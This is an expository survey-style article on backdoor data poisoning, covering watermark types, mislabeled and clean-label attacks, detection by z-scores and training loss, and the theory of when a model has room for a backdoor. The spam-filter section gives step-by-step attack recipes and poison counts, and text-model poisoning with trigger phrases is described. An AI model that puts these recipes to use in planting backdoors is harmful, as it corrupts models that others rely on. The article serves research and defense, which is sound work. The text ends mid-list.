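# Adversarial training against backdoor poisoning with mislabeled, watermarked examples

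## Backdoor poisoning and adversarial training: the basics

A machine-learning model with a backdoor works normally on ordinary inputs but makes the errors an attacker wants on inputs that carry a particular mark, also called a watermark, trigger or patch. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker creates this behavior by adding a small number of marked examples to the training data, usually with a wrong label. A model that trains on them learns to associate the mark with the label.

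Adversarial training was developed to defend against slight changes to an input, which can often fool a trained model, rather than against backdoor poisoning. It trains the model on altered inputs, each chosen to be as hard for the model as a set limit allows. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, noted that few earlier studies had been able to show that it also works against backdoors, although they described the belief that it does as common. One might expect it to work because stamping a watermark on an input also alters it.

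### How the attack works

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, illustrate the attack with a spam filter. A company trains a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) on emails that people have labeled "spam" or "not spam". An attacker who wants spam to get through proceeds like this:

1. Choose a target label, the label that the model should give to watermarked inputs. Here it is "not spam".
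2. Collect examples from the other class, in this case typical spam that the filter would catch.
3. Stamp the watermark on each of them. An invisible pixel or a special character will do.
4. Relabel them all "not spam".
5. Add them to the training set and wait for the company to train its filter.
6. Put the same watermark on new spam and send it.

The filter now lets most of the watermarked spam through, because in training the watermark was the best predictor of the false label. It handles unmarked mail as before, so the company has little reason to suspect anything.

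A watermark can be visible, but it must not change the input's correct label. Manoj and Blum require the stamping function to satisfy $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$, where $h^*$ gives every input its true label. For example, spam with an odd character added is still spam. If stamping a stop sign actually turned it into a speed-limit sign, a model that classified it as one would be correct, and there would be no attack.

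The attacker's power varies from paper to paper. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) assumed that a customer pays a dishonest firm to train a model. The firm can poison the data and also adjust the training settings until the backdoor works, as Gu and colleagues sometimes had to do in their experiments. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who adds a few examples to the training set but can't see the other examples and knows nothing about the model. An insider on a data-collection team could do this, as could a stranger who posts pictures where a web crawler will find them.

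### Three kinds of watermark

The simplest watermark is a patch, a small pattern that replaces part of an image. Write $x$ for the original image, $t$ for the pattern, and $m$ for a mask, which is a grid of zeros and ones with the ones where the patch goes. The stamped image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The patch goes back to *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues first tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using either one bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no unmarked digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They then moved to traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the patch. The poisoned detector took 90.3% of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs. When the researchers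 stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Chen and colleagues introduced the blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. Their patterns included a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. An attacker can use a low $\alpha$ for the poisons, to hide the watermark from anyone who looks through the training data, and a higher one at test time, to make the attack succeed more often. In one of their face recognition experiments, the attacker blended a pair of purple sunglasses into 57 training photographs at $\alpha = 0.2$, where the glasses are hard to see. At test time the glasses appeared at full strength, as if the person were wearing them, and the attack worked more than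 90% of the time.

An additive watermark applies the same fixed change $\eta$ to every input:

$$x' = x + \eta.$$

This form is convenient for theory. Suppose the true label depends only on the sign of $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the input's features. Any $\eta$ at right angles to the weights $w^*$ adds zero to that sum, so it cannot change the true label and automatically meets Manoj and Blum's condition. The same form is also useful in practice with images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) made a corner pattern less visible by adding a fixed amount to some pixels and subtracting it from others, instead of painting them white and black as the original attack did.

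In text, a word or phrase (a trigger phrase) plays the watermark's part.

### Mislabeled and clean-label attacks

The spam attack is a mislabeled attack (also called "dirty-label") because its poisoned examples come from other classes but carry the target label. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example belongs to the target class, so someone who checks the labels by hand finds no errors.

Wrong labels make an attacker's poisons easier to detect. Turner and colleagues put 100 mislabeled poisons into a training set of 50,000 images, then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images they knew to be clean. They used it to rank the whole training set by loss, which measures how badly a model's output fits the label. Among the 300 images with the highest loss, they found about 20 of the poisons, plainly mislabeled. That is only a fifth of the poisons, but a few obvious labeling errors may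 be enough to make someone look further. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reaches a similar judgment about the field as a whole, rating clean-label attacks as far harder to detect.

Backdoor poisoning is harder when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. Turner and colleagues first stamped the watermark on correctly labeled pictures, such as birds labeled "bird". Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. A model can recognize the bird without the watermark, so it learns to rely little on the watermark. They then altered the pictures slightly before stamping them, which made the bird hard for a model to recognize but still recognizable to a person. One method changed pixels to raise the loss of another, already trained model, and the other used an image generator to move the picture partway toward a different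 class.

Even with such tricks, clean-label attacks generally need more poison and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). There are exceptions, such as the attack in *Narcissus* (2022), which keeps its labels correct and works by poisoning 0.05% of the training set. Still, a model comes to rely on the watermark for different reasons in the two cases. The rest of the image conflicts with the label in a mislabeled poison but supports it, perhaps weakly, in a clean-label one. A defense that stops one kind of attack may well have no effect on the other.

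### Measuring a backdoor

Three numbers describe most experiments. The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary, unmarked test inputs. The attack success rate is the share of watermarked test inputs from other classes to which the model $f$ gives the target label. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(\text{patch}(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right].$$

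Without the condition after the bar, some correct answers would count as successes for the attacker. If the target label is "bird", for example, correctly labeling a watermarked bird would count as one. With ten equally common classes, a model with no backdoor would then score 10%.

Poison rates can look small when they are measured against the whole dataset but the poisons all share one label. Chen and colleagues needed 115 blended poisons among about 600,000 photographs, or roughly 0.02%, to pass an 80% attack success rate. Their dataset covered 1,283 people, so the average person had fewer than 500 photographs, and 115 more is a large addition to one person's label. The *Narcissus* rate of 0.05% is likewise 0.5% of the target class.

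Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor because an ordinary test set contains no watermarks. Gu and colleagues tested the single-pixel patch on MNIST, trying all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The poisoned networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normal network, and sometimes lower. They gave watermarked digits the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. Training accuracy does not reveal the backdoor either, because a model that has learned it gives each poisoned example its training-set label, which counts as correct.

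Owners can use the same technique to mark their models and datasets. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains how a company can train its model to give fixed wrong labels to marked images and later recognize a stolen copy by those labels. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) mentions a similar use for datasets. These watermarks are different from the ones that help people detect AI-generated text and images.

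### Adversarial training

Backdoor attacks are related to an older kind of attack, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model gets them wrong. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by how widely the alteration works. An adversarial alteration is usually computed for one input, whereas a backdoor's watermark works on any input and in any model trained on the poisoned data.

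Ordinary training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small over inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a second problem inside that one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The perturbation set $S$ contains the alterations considered for each input. The inner maximization finds the alteration $\delta$ in $S$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the model so that the average loss is small even under these worst-case alterations.

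For images, $S$ is usually an L-infinity range, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. A common cap is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a pixel at 100 can take any value from 92 to 108, and every pixel can change at once. To a person, the result looks much like the original. Gao and colleagues also tested an L2 range, which limits the overall size of the change; a spatial range, in which pixels shift position; and a perceptual range, which limits how different the image looks by a measure meant to mimic human vision.

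No formula gives the worst alteration directly, so the training procedure searches for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the training image plus a random alteration within the range.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
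4. Wherever a value has left the permitted range, set it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Then update the model on the altered image, using the label in the training set.

In symbols, with step size $s$ and $\Pi$ for the setting-back in step 4, one round is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k} + s\,\text{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right).$$

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds of the search with a step of 2 and a cap of 8. The search could get stuck at a mediocre alteration, so they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that the search seldom misses an alteration with a much higher loss, though it cannot rule out a rare one that gradients do not lead to.

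The defender cares about the robust loss, the error rate when every input may be altered in the worst way the perturbation set allows. Experiments give only a lower bound on it, because any search can miss the worst case. Many defenses looked strong until someone broke them with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, observe that adversarial training has consistently withstood such attacks, which is why it remains the standard of comparison.

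Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. The early CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, against 95.2% for the same network with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, shows that the loss has persisted. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255, the robust models averaged 7.59 percentage points less clean accuracy than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average gap was 17.47 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison reached 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy.

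The search also slows training. Each round needs its own gradient computation, so training with $K$ rounds takes roughly $K$ times as long as ordinary training. Johnson and Rim replaced the search on MNIST with a penalty computed from the network's weights and activations. This takes about as long as 2.8 rounds, but it matches 40-round training only for very small alterations.

### Why it might stop a backdoor

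Adversarial training might defend against backdoors. If a watermarked photograph of a dog lies within the perturbation set around the original photograph, adversarial training has already pushed the model to label it "dog", like every other image in the set. The watermark should then no longer change the label.

The obvious difficulty is that a watermark can change pixels by more than adversarial training usually allows. A patch can turn a black pixel white, a change of 255 levels, while the usual cap is 8. Even a faint blend at $\alpha = 0.2$ can change a pixel by up to 51 levels. The labels pose a subtler problem, because adversarial training treats every training label as correct, including the ones the attacker chose for mislabeled poisons. It therefore trains the model to keep giving a watermarked dog the target label under any pixel changes within the cap, just as it trains the model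 to keep classifying a clean dog as a dog.

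## Why a model treats the watermark as evidence for the label

Training treats every label as correct, so a model learns whatever features help predict the labels, even features unrelated to the task. An attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately creates a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself.

### How strong the link looks in the data

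Take a training set of 50,000 images in ten equal classes. Of these, 500 carry the watermark, and all 500 have the target label, "bird". If the watermark had nothing to do with the label, only about 10% of the watermarked images, or 50, would be labeled "bird". A z-score measures how far the actual share lies from the expected one, in standard deviations:

$$z=\frac{p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

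Here $p$ is the share of watermarked images with the target label, $p_0$ is the share one would expect without a link, and $n$ is the number of watermarked images. In the example,

$$z=\frac{1-0.1}{\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9/500}}\approx 67.$$

Chance alone rarely produces a score above 3. (If the attacker relabeled 500 images from other classes, "bird" makes up 11% of the dataset, but using that figure for $p_0$ only lowers the score to about 64.) Even five watermarked images would score 6.7.

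He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, used this statistic to clean poisoned text. They computed a z-score for each pairing of a label with a word or with a grammatical pattern from a sentence's parse tree. They then picked out the pairs with extreme scores, usually 18 or more standard deviations from the average, and deleted every training example that contained one of those pairs. The method needs neither a trained model nor any data known to be clean.

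The experiments used four datasets (film reviews, offensive language, news topics and question answering) with 11,916 to 108,000 training texts. Three attacks each poisoned 20% of the training data with mislabeled examples. The first inserted rare strings such as "cf" and "mb", and the second inserted a whole sentence, such as "I watched this movie". The third paraphrased the text into an unusual sentence structure, which turned a review calling a film "a charming and often affecting journey" into "when he 's charming, he 's charming". Without a defense, all three attacks succeeded at least 95.9% of the time.

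After filtering, the two insertion attacks did little better than against a model trained without poisoned examples. On film reviews they succeeded 9.0% and 3.4% of the time, compared with 9.0% and 2.9% for a clean model, which also mislabels some of the marked texts. Clean accuracy hardly changed, although the filter removed between 3.5% and 37.6% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and attack.

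The paraphrasing attack was harder to stop. On news topics the filter removed about 93% of the poisoned examples, but the rest still made up roughly 2% of the remaining data, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The method also depends on counting the right features. When He and colleagues scored pairs of neighboring words instead of single words, the success rate of the rare-string attack on film reviews went back to 100%, probably because the strings landed in random places and so had different neighbors each time. Images are a bigger problem, since they have no ready-made list of words to count.

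### Why fitting the poisons requires the watermark

Mislabeling the watermarked images nearly forces a model to use the watermark, which a strong correlation alone would not do. Suppose the attacker took the 500 images evenly from the other nine classes, so that about 56 of them show dogs. The training set then has about 4,944 ordinary dogs labeled "dog" and 56 watermarked dogs labeled "bird". Fur and snouts appear in both groups, so they cannot explain the difference in labels. To fit the 56 mislabeled dogs, the model must either use the watermark or memorize each picture, and memorizing takes more capacity.

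A small calculation shows the size of this pressure. Let a model's score for "bird" be $s+b$, where $s$ comes from everything else in the image and $b$ is the weight on the watermark. The model turns the score into a probability with the usual S-shaped function $\sigma$. For a watermarked image labeled "bird", the standard training loss pushes $b$ upward with a force of

$$1-\sigma(s+b).$$

For a mislabeled dog with $s=-5$, the force starts at 0.993 when $b=0$, and $b$ must pass 5 before the model predicts "bird". For a correctly labeled bird with $s=5$, the force starts at only 0.007, nearly 150 times weaker. This fits Turner and colleagues' finding that their clean-label attack worked much better once they made the birds hard to recognize, which lowers $s$ and restores some of the force.

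At the start of training, the model recognizes neither dogs nor birds, so $s$ is near zero and the force is 0.5 for both. A clean-label watermark can therefore gain some weight before the model learns what birds look like. With a mislabeled watermark, the force grows as the model learns what dogs look like.

In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw signs of the same conflict inside a network. They attached a two-layer side branch to a deeper image model and trained both together on CIFAR-10 data that included mislabeled images with a patch. After one pass through the data, the side branch grouped most of the poisoned images into a tight cluster. The deeper network scattered them, often placing them near their true classes, which suggests it was still responding to the original objects.

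Correct labels reduce the pressure on a model to learn the watermark, but a few correctly labeled, watermarked examples can still link it to the label. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, stamped patterns on a handful of correctly labeled images in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000. They counted how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the target label's probability by more than 10 percentage points. With strong random noise as the pattern, one to three stamped training images markedly raised that count. This effect is much weaker than a successful attack, because the model's prediction need not change. Accuracy on stamped test images dropped further only at around 10 to 100 stamped training images. Patterns spread over the whole image generally created a stronger link than small, compact ones.

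### How quickly a model learns the link

Models often learn a backdoor early in training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Models also tended to learn the more successful attacks faster.

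Li and colleagues attribute this to poisoned examples being easier to learn than clean ones. Clean photographs of dogs vary a great deal, and some are hard to recognize. The poisons all carry a similar signal and share one label, so each pushes the model in much the same direction. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) uses this idea to measure a model's vulnerability by how steeply the loss on poisoned examples falls as the model gradually learns them, with a steeper fall indicating greater vulnerability.

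This is consistent with the earlier result of Turner and colleagues, who found mislabeled poisons among the images with the highest loss. They measured loss with a model trained only on clean images. That model had not learned to associate the watermark with a label, so a dog labeled "bird" had a high loss. Once a model has learned that association, it can easily predict "bird" from the watermark, and the loss is low.

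Three of the nine attacks were exceptions and took longer than two epochs. Two of these keep their labels correct, as one would expect if correct labels push the model less strongly toward the watermark. One adds a wave pattern to images of the target class, and the other, feature collision, works on the model's internal representation of an image. The third slow attack, the latent backdoor, also works on internal representations. But Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, which also keeps its labels correct, was among the fast ones.

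Later work found more exceptions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a broad comparison of attacks and defenses, confirms that the loss usually falls faster on poisons than on clean images, especially at higher poison rates. But in some runs with the simple patch attack, the backdoor worked even though the loss on poisons was no lower than on clean images. Zhu and colleagues' side branch took longer to reliably learn more complex watermarks, such as a slight warping of the image or a pattern that varies from image to image. This gave the main network time to learn the backdoor too.

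The model learns poisons faster than clean images only on average. Li and colleagues point out that some poisons keep a high loss, while many clean images have a low loss after about 20 epochs. Deleting the images with the lowest loss would therefore miss some poisons and remove clean data, so defenses that build on fast learning first have to widen the gap in loss between the two groups.

### Planted links and natural shortcuts

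Models pick up spurious correlations without any attacker. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a model that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so the model can score well by using the background, but it then fails on a landbird in front of a lake. Models that diagnose pneumonia have relied on marks identifying the hospital, and image classifiers have relied on photographers' tags. The survey calls it a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on such a feature.

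The survey separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those that arise in collecting the data, such as a photographer's tag that happens to appear on only one class. It counts backdoor poisoning among the latter, as a deliberate case. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, put the likeness formally. In the poisoned training data,

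$$P(\text{target label}\mid\text{watermark})=1,$$

whereas in the real world the watermark should make no difference to the label. A background likewise has one relation to the label in training and another in use.

Models learn both kinds of link for similar reasons. A training set pairs images with labels but doesn't mark which parts of an image should matter, and a simple feature is often easier to learn than the shape of a bird or a dog.

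The background and the watermark differ in how often they appear and how reliably they predict the label. Every bird photograph has a background, but only 1% of the images in the earlier example have a watermark. Some waterbirds appear on land, and training on these exceptions pushes the model to use the bird itself. The 500 watermarked images all have the same label. A weaker natural link can still have a higher z-score because it appears in more images. If 4,000 of the 50,000 images had a certain background and 60% of those shared one label, the score would be about 105, against 67 for the watermark.

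A typical natural shortcut resembles a clean-label attack more than an attack that uses mislabeled examples. In most training photographs of birds, the bird and its background predict the same label, so the model can fit the data using either.

An attacker can also deliberately pick a mark that ordinary test images lack, whereas someone who tests a bird classifier on varied photographs will eventually come across a landbird by a lake.

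Rare natural shortcuts fall in between. Yang and colleagues removed every photograph with a certain setting, such as autumn, from a training set and then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs were enough to make the model significantly more likely to predict that object in other pictures with that setting. They also describe a face classifier whose training data included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then rated any picture with a pink background as more likely to show him.

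### Telling a planted feature from a natural one

If a watermark is another predictive feature, a defender needs some way to decide which features do not belong. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that the data alone cannot show this. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Cats in hats are unusual but possible, so a detector would have no obvious reason to flag them.

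Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data, because the model has already learned associations that most definitions would count as backdoors. Models trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to predict "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to another picture, and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes "deer" a more likely prediction.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some defenses assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network, and others assume that the watermark is small. Attackers can design around both assumptions. Another defense, inverse self-paced learning, assumes that training on the poisons does not help the model with clean examples. This assumption is plausible for a dog labeled "bird" but less so for a correctly labeled bird. In their experiments,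 the defense brought accuracy on watermarked images back above 85% in all four mislabeled settings, but to only 71.27% in one of the clean-label settings.

Their own assumption is that the watermark is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a given feature, measured as how clearly it favors their training label, when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

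$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

The model should rarely give watermarked images the target label when trained without poisons, but it must do so often when trained with all of them for the attack to succeed. $g$ therefore has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If another equally common feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor, and a defense would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

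To test this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks, four mislabeled and four clean-label, and estimated how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. For seven of the attacks, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with a score of at least 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the eighth, a mislabeled attack with a 5% poison rate, the score was 60.9. Half the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned examples, so the model had already learned the backdoor and one more made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the score to 99.34.

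They then searched for the strongest group of examples, deleted the top-scoring 10% of the data (20% for the heavily poisoned case) and retrained the model. Accuracy on watermarked images, which had been as low as 10.67%, rose to between 83% and 85% in every setting. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

It is sensible to assume that a successful backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, but the strongest feature isn't necessarily malicious. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, since a single extra photograph can noticeably improve a model's accuracy on that breed. A method that deletes the strongest feature could remove such photographs from a dataset that has no poison in it. An attacker might also settle for a watermark slightly weaker than some natural feature. The natural feature may then be the better backdoor,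 but the model's owner still has to worry about the watermark.

The hat example works because every label is correct. When an attack uses mislabeled examples, the defender can also look for wrong labels, but this requires outside knowledge of what the labels mean. Relying on that knowledge is an assumption of the kind Khaddaj and colleagues call for.

### How far methods carry over

Both surveys recommend that research on shortcuts and research on backdoors borrow from each other. Liu and colleagues found only a few works that join the two fields, including the z-score filter. Another of these works trains a deliberately biased model to capture the watermark, then trains a second model to use features independent of it. Liu and colleagues also suggest that signs used to spot poisons, such as training loss and neuron activity, could help find natural shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts* likewise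 proposes finding shortcuts with a backdoor detector that checks whether a model's answer stays the same when the input values are scaled up. These are mostly proposals for future work.

Many methods for preventing shortcut learning require information that the victim of a backdoor lacks. One common method balances the training data so that, for example, waterbirds appear equally often on land and on water, but this requires knowing which feature is the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore tried methods that don't require this knowledge. Adding random noise to the inputs and penalizing large weights both weakened the planted link with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed it completely.

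The transfer is imperfect even between text and images. Zhu and colleagues note that attacks on text usually poison the fine-tuning of a model that has already learned from clean data, so the poisoned examples are distinct from the start. In an image model trained from scratch, clean and poisoned examples are much more mixed together, so methods that rely on separating them work less well.

Invariant learning, which Liu and colleagues suggest adapting to backdoors, is also hard to apply to watermarks because an attacker has no reason to provide the data it needs. The method compares data from several environments and keeps the features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. Photographs from a new region might include waterbirds on land, which would show that the background does not reliably predict the label. The defender would need examples in which the watermark appears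 with other labels to show the same for the watermark.

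## When a model has room for a backdoor

A model can hold a backdoor only if it can give watermarked inputs the wrong label while still labeling ordinary inputs correctly. That depends on the rules it can represent and on where the ordinary data lie. Manoj and Blum turned this into an exact condition for mislabeled attacks on models that sort inputs into two classes.

### The setting

The two labels are +1 and −1. The learner, meaning whoever trains the model, picks a rule from a fixed collection $H$, such as all rules that separate the classes with a straight line. Ordinary inputs come from a probability distribution $D$. The true rule $h^*$ belongs to $H$, so at least one rule in $H$ makes no mistakes. The learner picks a rule that makes the fewest errors on the training set and, if several rules tie, may pick any of them.

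The attacker knows $D$ and $h^*$. They choose a target label $t$ and a watermark that leaves true labels unchanged, then stamp $m$ random examples from the other class and label them $t$. The attack succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- Some rule in $H$ fits every training example, clean and poisoned.
- However many clean examples there are, the learner's rule gives the label $t$ to at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of new watermarked inputs from the other class, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

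Given enough clean data, the learner's rule will also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. Ordinary inputs have $x_2 = 0$ and $x_1$ between −1 and 1. The true label is the sign of $x_1$. The learner can use any rule of the form $\text{sign}(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, which separates the classes with a line through the origin.

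The watermark adds $(0,1)$. This leaves $x_1$ alone, so the true label stays the same. With +1 as the target label, the attacker takes negative examples such as $(-0.6, 0)$, turns them into $(-0.6, 1)$ and labels them +1. Now consider the rule

$$\hat h(x)=\text{sign}(x_1+2x_2).$$

On ordinary inputs the second term is zero, so the rule is always right. On stamped inputs the sum is $x_1+2$, which is at least 1, so the label is always +1. The dividing line has tilted but still crosses the first axis at the origin, so every ordinary input stays on the same side of it.

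Any weight above 1 on $x_2$ would create the backdoor, but a single poison may not force the learner to use one. After training on $(-0.6,1)$ alone, the learner could choose a weight of 0.7, which fits the poison but still labels $(-0.9,1)$ correctly. More poisons make the backdoor more reliable. If the negative values of $x_1$ are spread evenly between −1 and 0, then $m$ poisons leave at most $1/(m+1)$ of stamped negative inputs correctly labeled on average, even if the learner picks the rule that helps the attacker least among those that fit the training data. With 99 poisons, this bound is 1%.

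This calculation does not depend on the number of clean examples. The 99 poisons work as well among a million clean examples (0.01% of the data) as among a thousand (9%).

### Memorization capacity

In the example, the learner can label the stamped inputs either way without changing a single ordinary prediction. Manoj and Blum count the separate regions that a model can treat like this and call the number its memorization capacity. Given a family $\mathcal{C}$ of regions, the capacity is the largest $k$ for which $\mathcal{C}$ contains $k$ non-overlapping, non-empty regions $X_1,\dots,X_k$ with the following property. For every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some rule $\hat h$ in $H$ satisfies

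$$\hat h(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1.$$

For a backdoor, each relevant region is the set of inputs produced by stamping a watermark on every input from the non-target class. In two dimensions, this region is the line segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(0,1)$. The rule $\text{sign}(x_1)$ labels the segment −1 and $\text{sign}(x_1+2x_2)$ labels it +1, so the capacity is at least one.

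Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of at least one for these regions makes an attack possible. The number of poisons that suffices is, up to a constant factor,

$$m \approx \frac{\text{VC}(H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The VC dimension $\text{VC}(H)$ is the largest number of points that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. It is a standard measure of flexibility, and memorization capacity never exceeds it.

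The proof has two steps. First, because the capacity is at least one, some rule in $H$ fits all the clean and poisoned examples, so the learner's rule must also have zero training error, although it may be a different rule. Second, by a standard result from learning theory, a rule from $H$ that fits enough random examples from one source will rarely err on new examples from that source. Since the learner's rule fits both the clean data and the poisons, it has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. With a capacity of $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ watermarks at once, each with its own target label.

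Conversely, if the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the success conditions with both error rates as low as the attacker likes. Suppose one could, and consider the region of stamped inputs. If ordinary inputs sometimes fall in that region, mislabeling it causes errors on them, so the clean error cannot shrink toward zero. If they never do, the model can label the region wrongly, as the attacker wants, or correctly, as $h^*$ does, without any error on ordinary data. The capacity would then be at least one, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero.

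The possibility result depends on wrong labels. If the poisons in the two-dimensional example were labeled correctly, $\text{sign}(x_1)$ would already fit the whole training set. Zero capacity is an obstacle to clean-label attacks too. It means that no available rule is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong on stamped ones, so no training data can produce one.

### How many poisons it takes

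The formula for $m$ does not depend on the size of the clean dataset, so the poison rate can be tiny as long as there are enough poisons, as in the blended attack by Chen and colleagues.

However, the formula can greatly overestimate how many poisons an attacker needs. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images takes 3,072 pixel values as input and has a VC dimension of 3,073. For $\varepsilon=\delta=5\%$, the formula gives about 61,500 poisons before the constant factor, more than the 50,000 images in the training set.

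Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that one poison can be enough for particular training methods. For linear classification, they assume that the learner minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)}\max(0,\,1-y\langle w,x\rangle),$$

which penalizes large weights $w$ and any example whose score is not at least 1 in the direction of its label. The poison is the bare watermark $r\cdot u$, labeled +1, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $r$ sets the strength. If ordinary data never vary along $u$ and are always zero there, only the poison affects the weight in that direction. While the poison's score is below 1, training pushes this weight up toward $Cr$, where the score would be $Cr^2$. Any $r$ above $1/\sqrt{C}$ is therefore strong enough to bring the score to 1.

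If scores on ordinary inputs always lie between $-B$ and $B$, adding $B$ times the poison to an input raises its score by at least $B$ and makes the label +1. The poisoned model makes the same predictions as a clean one on ordinary inputs.

An attacker who uses so few poisons needs a stronger watermark. If the attacker has to pick a random direction that ordinary data also use, the strength needed to guarantee success grows with the size of the training set, because one example has to outweigh all the others. In experiments on images, text and tables, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with much weaker poisons than their theory requires. They did not study whether a defender could spot the poison, which contains nothing but the watermark and might well stand out.

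### Linear models with unused directions

The two-dimensional example extends to any number of dimensions. Suppose inputs have $d$ features but ordinary data lie in a subspace of only $s$ dimensions, just as the data in the example lie on the first axis of the plane. There are $d-s$ directions at right angles to the data and to one another. A linear model can put a separate weight on each without changing its score for any ordinary input, so its capacity is at least $d-s$. If images with 3,072 pixel values all lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, a linear model would have room for at least 2,972 watermarks.

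The attacker need not know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works if $d$ is large enough:

1. Draw a random watermark of length 1. The part of it that lies within the data's subspace has a typical length of about $\sqrt{s/d}$.
2. Suppose every ordinary input is at least a distance $\gamma$, called the margin, from the true boundary. If the part inside the subspace is shorter than $\gamma$, the watermark cannot push any ordinary input across, so true labels stay the same.
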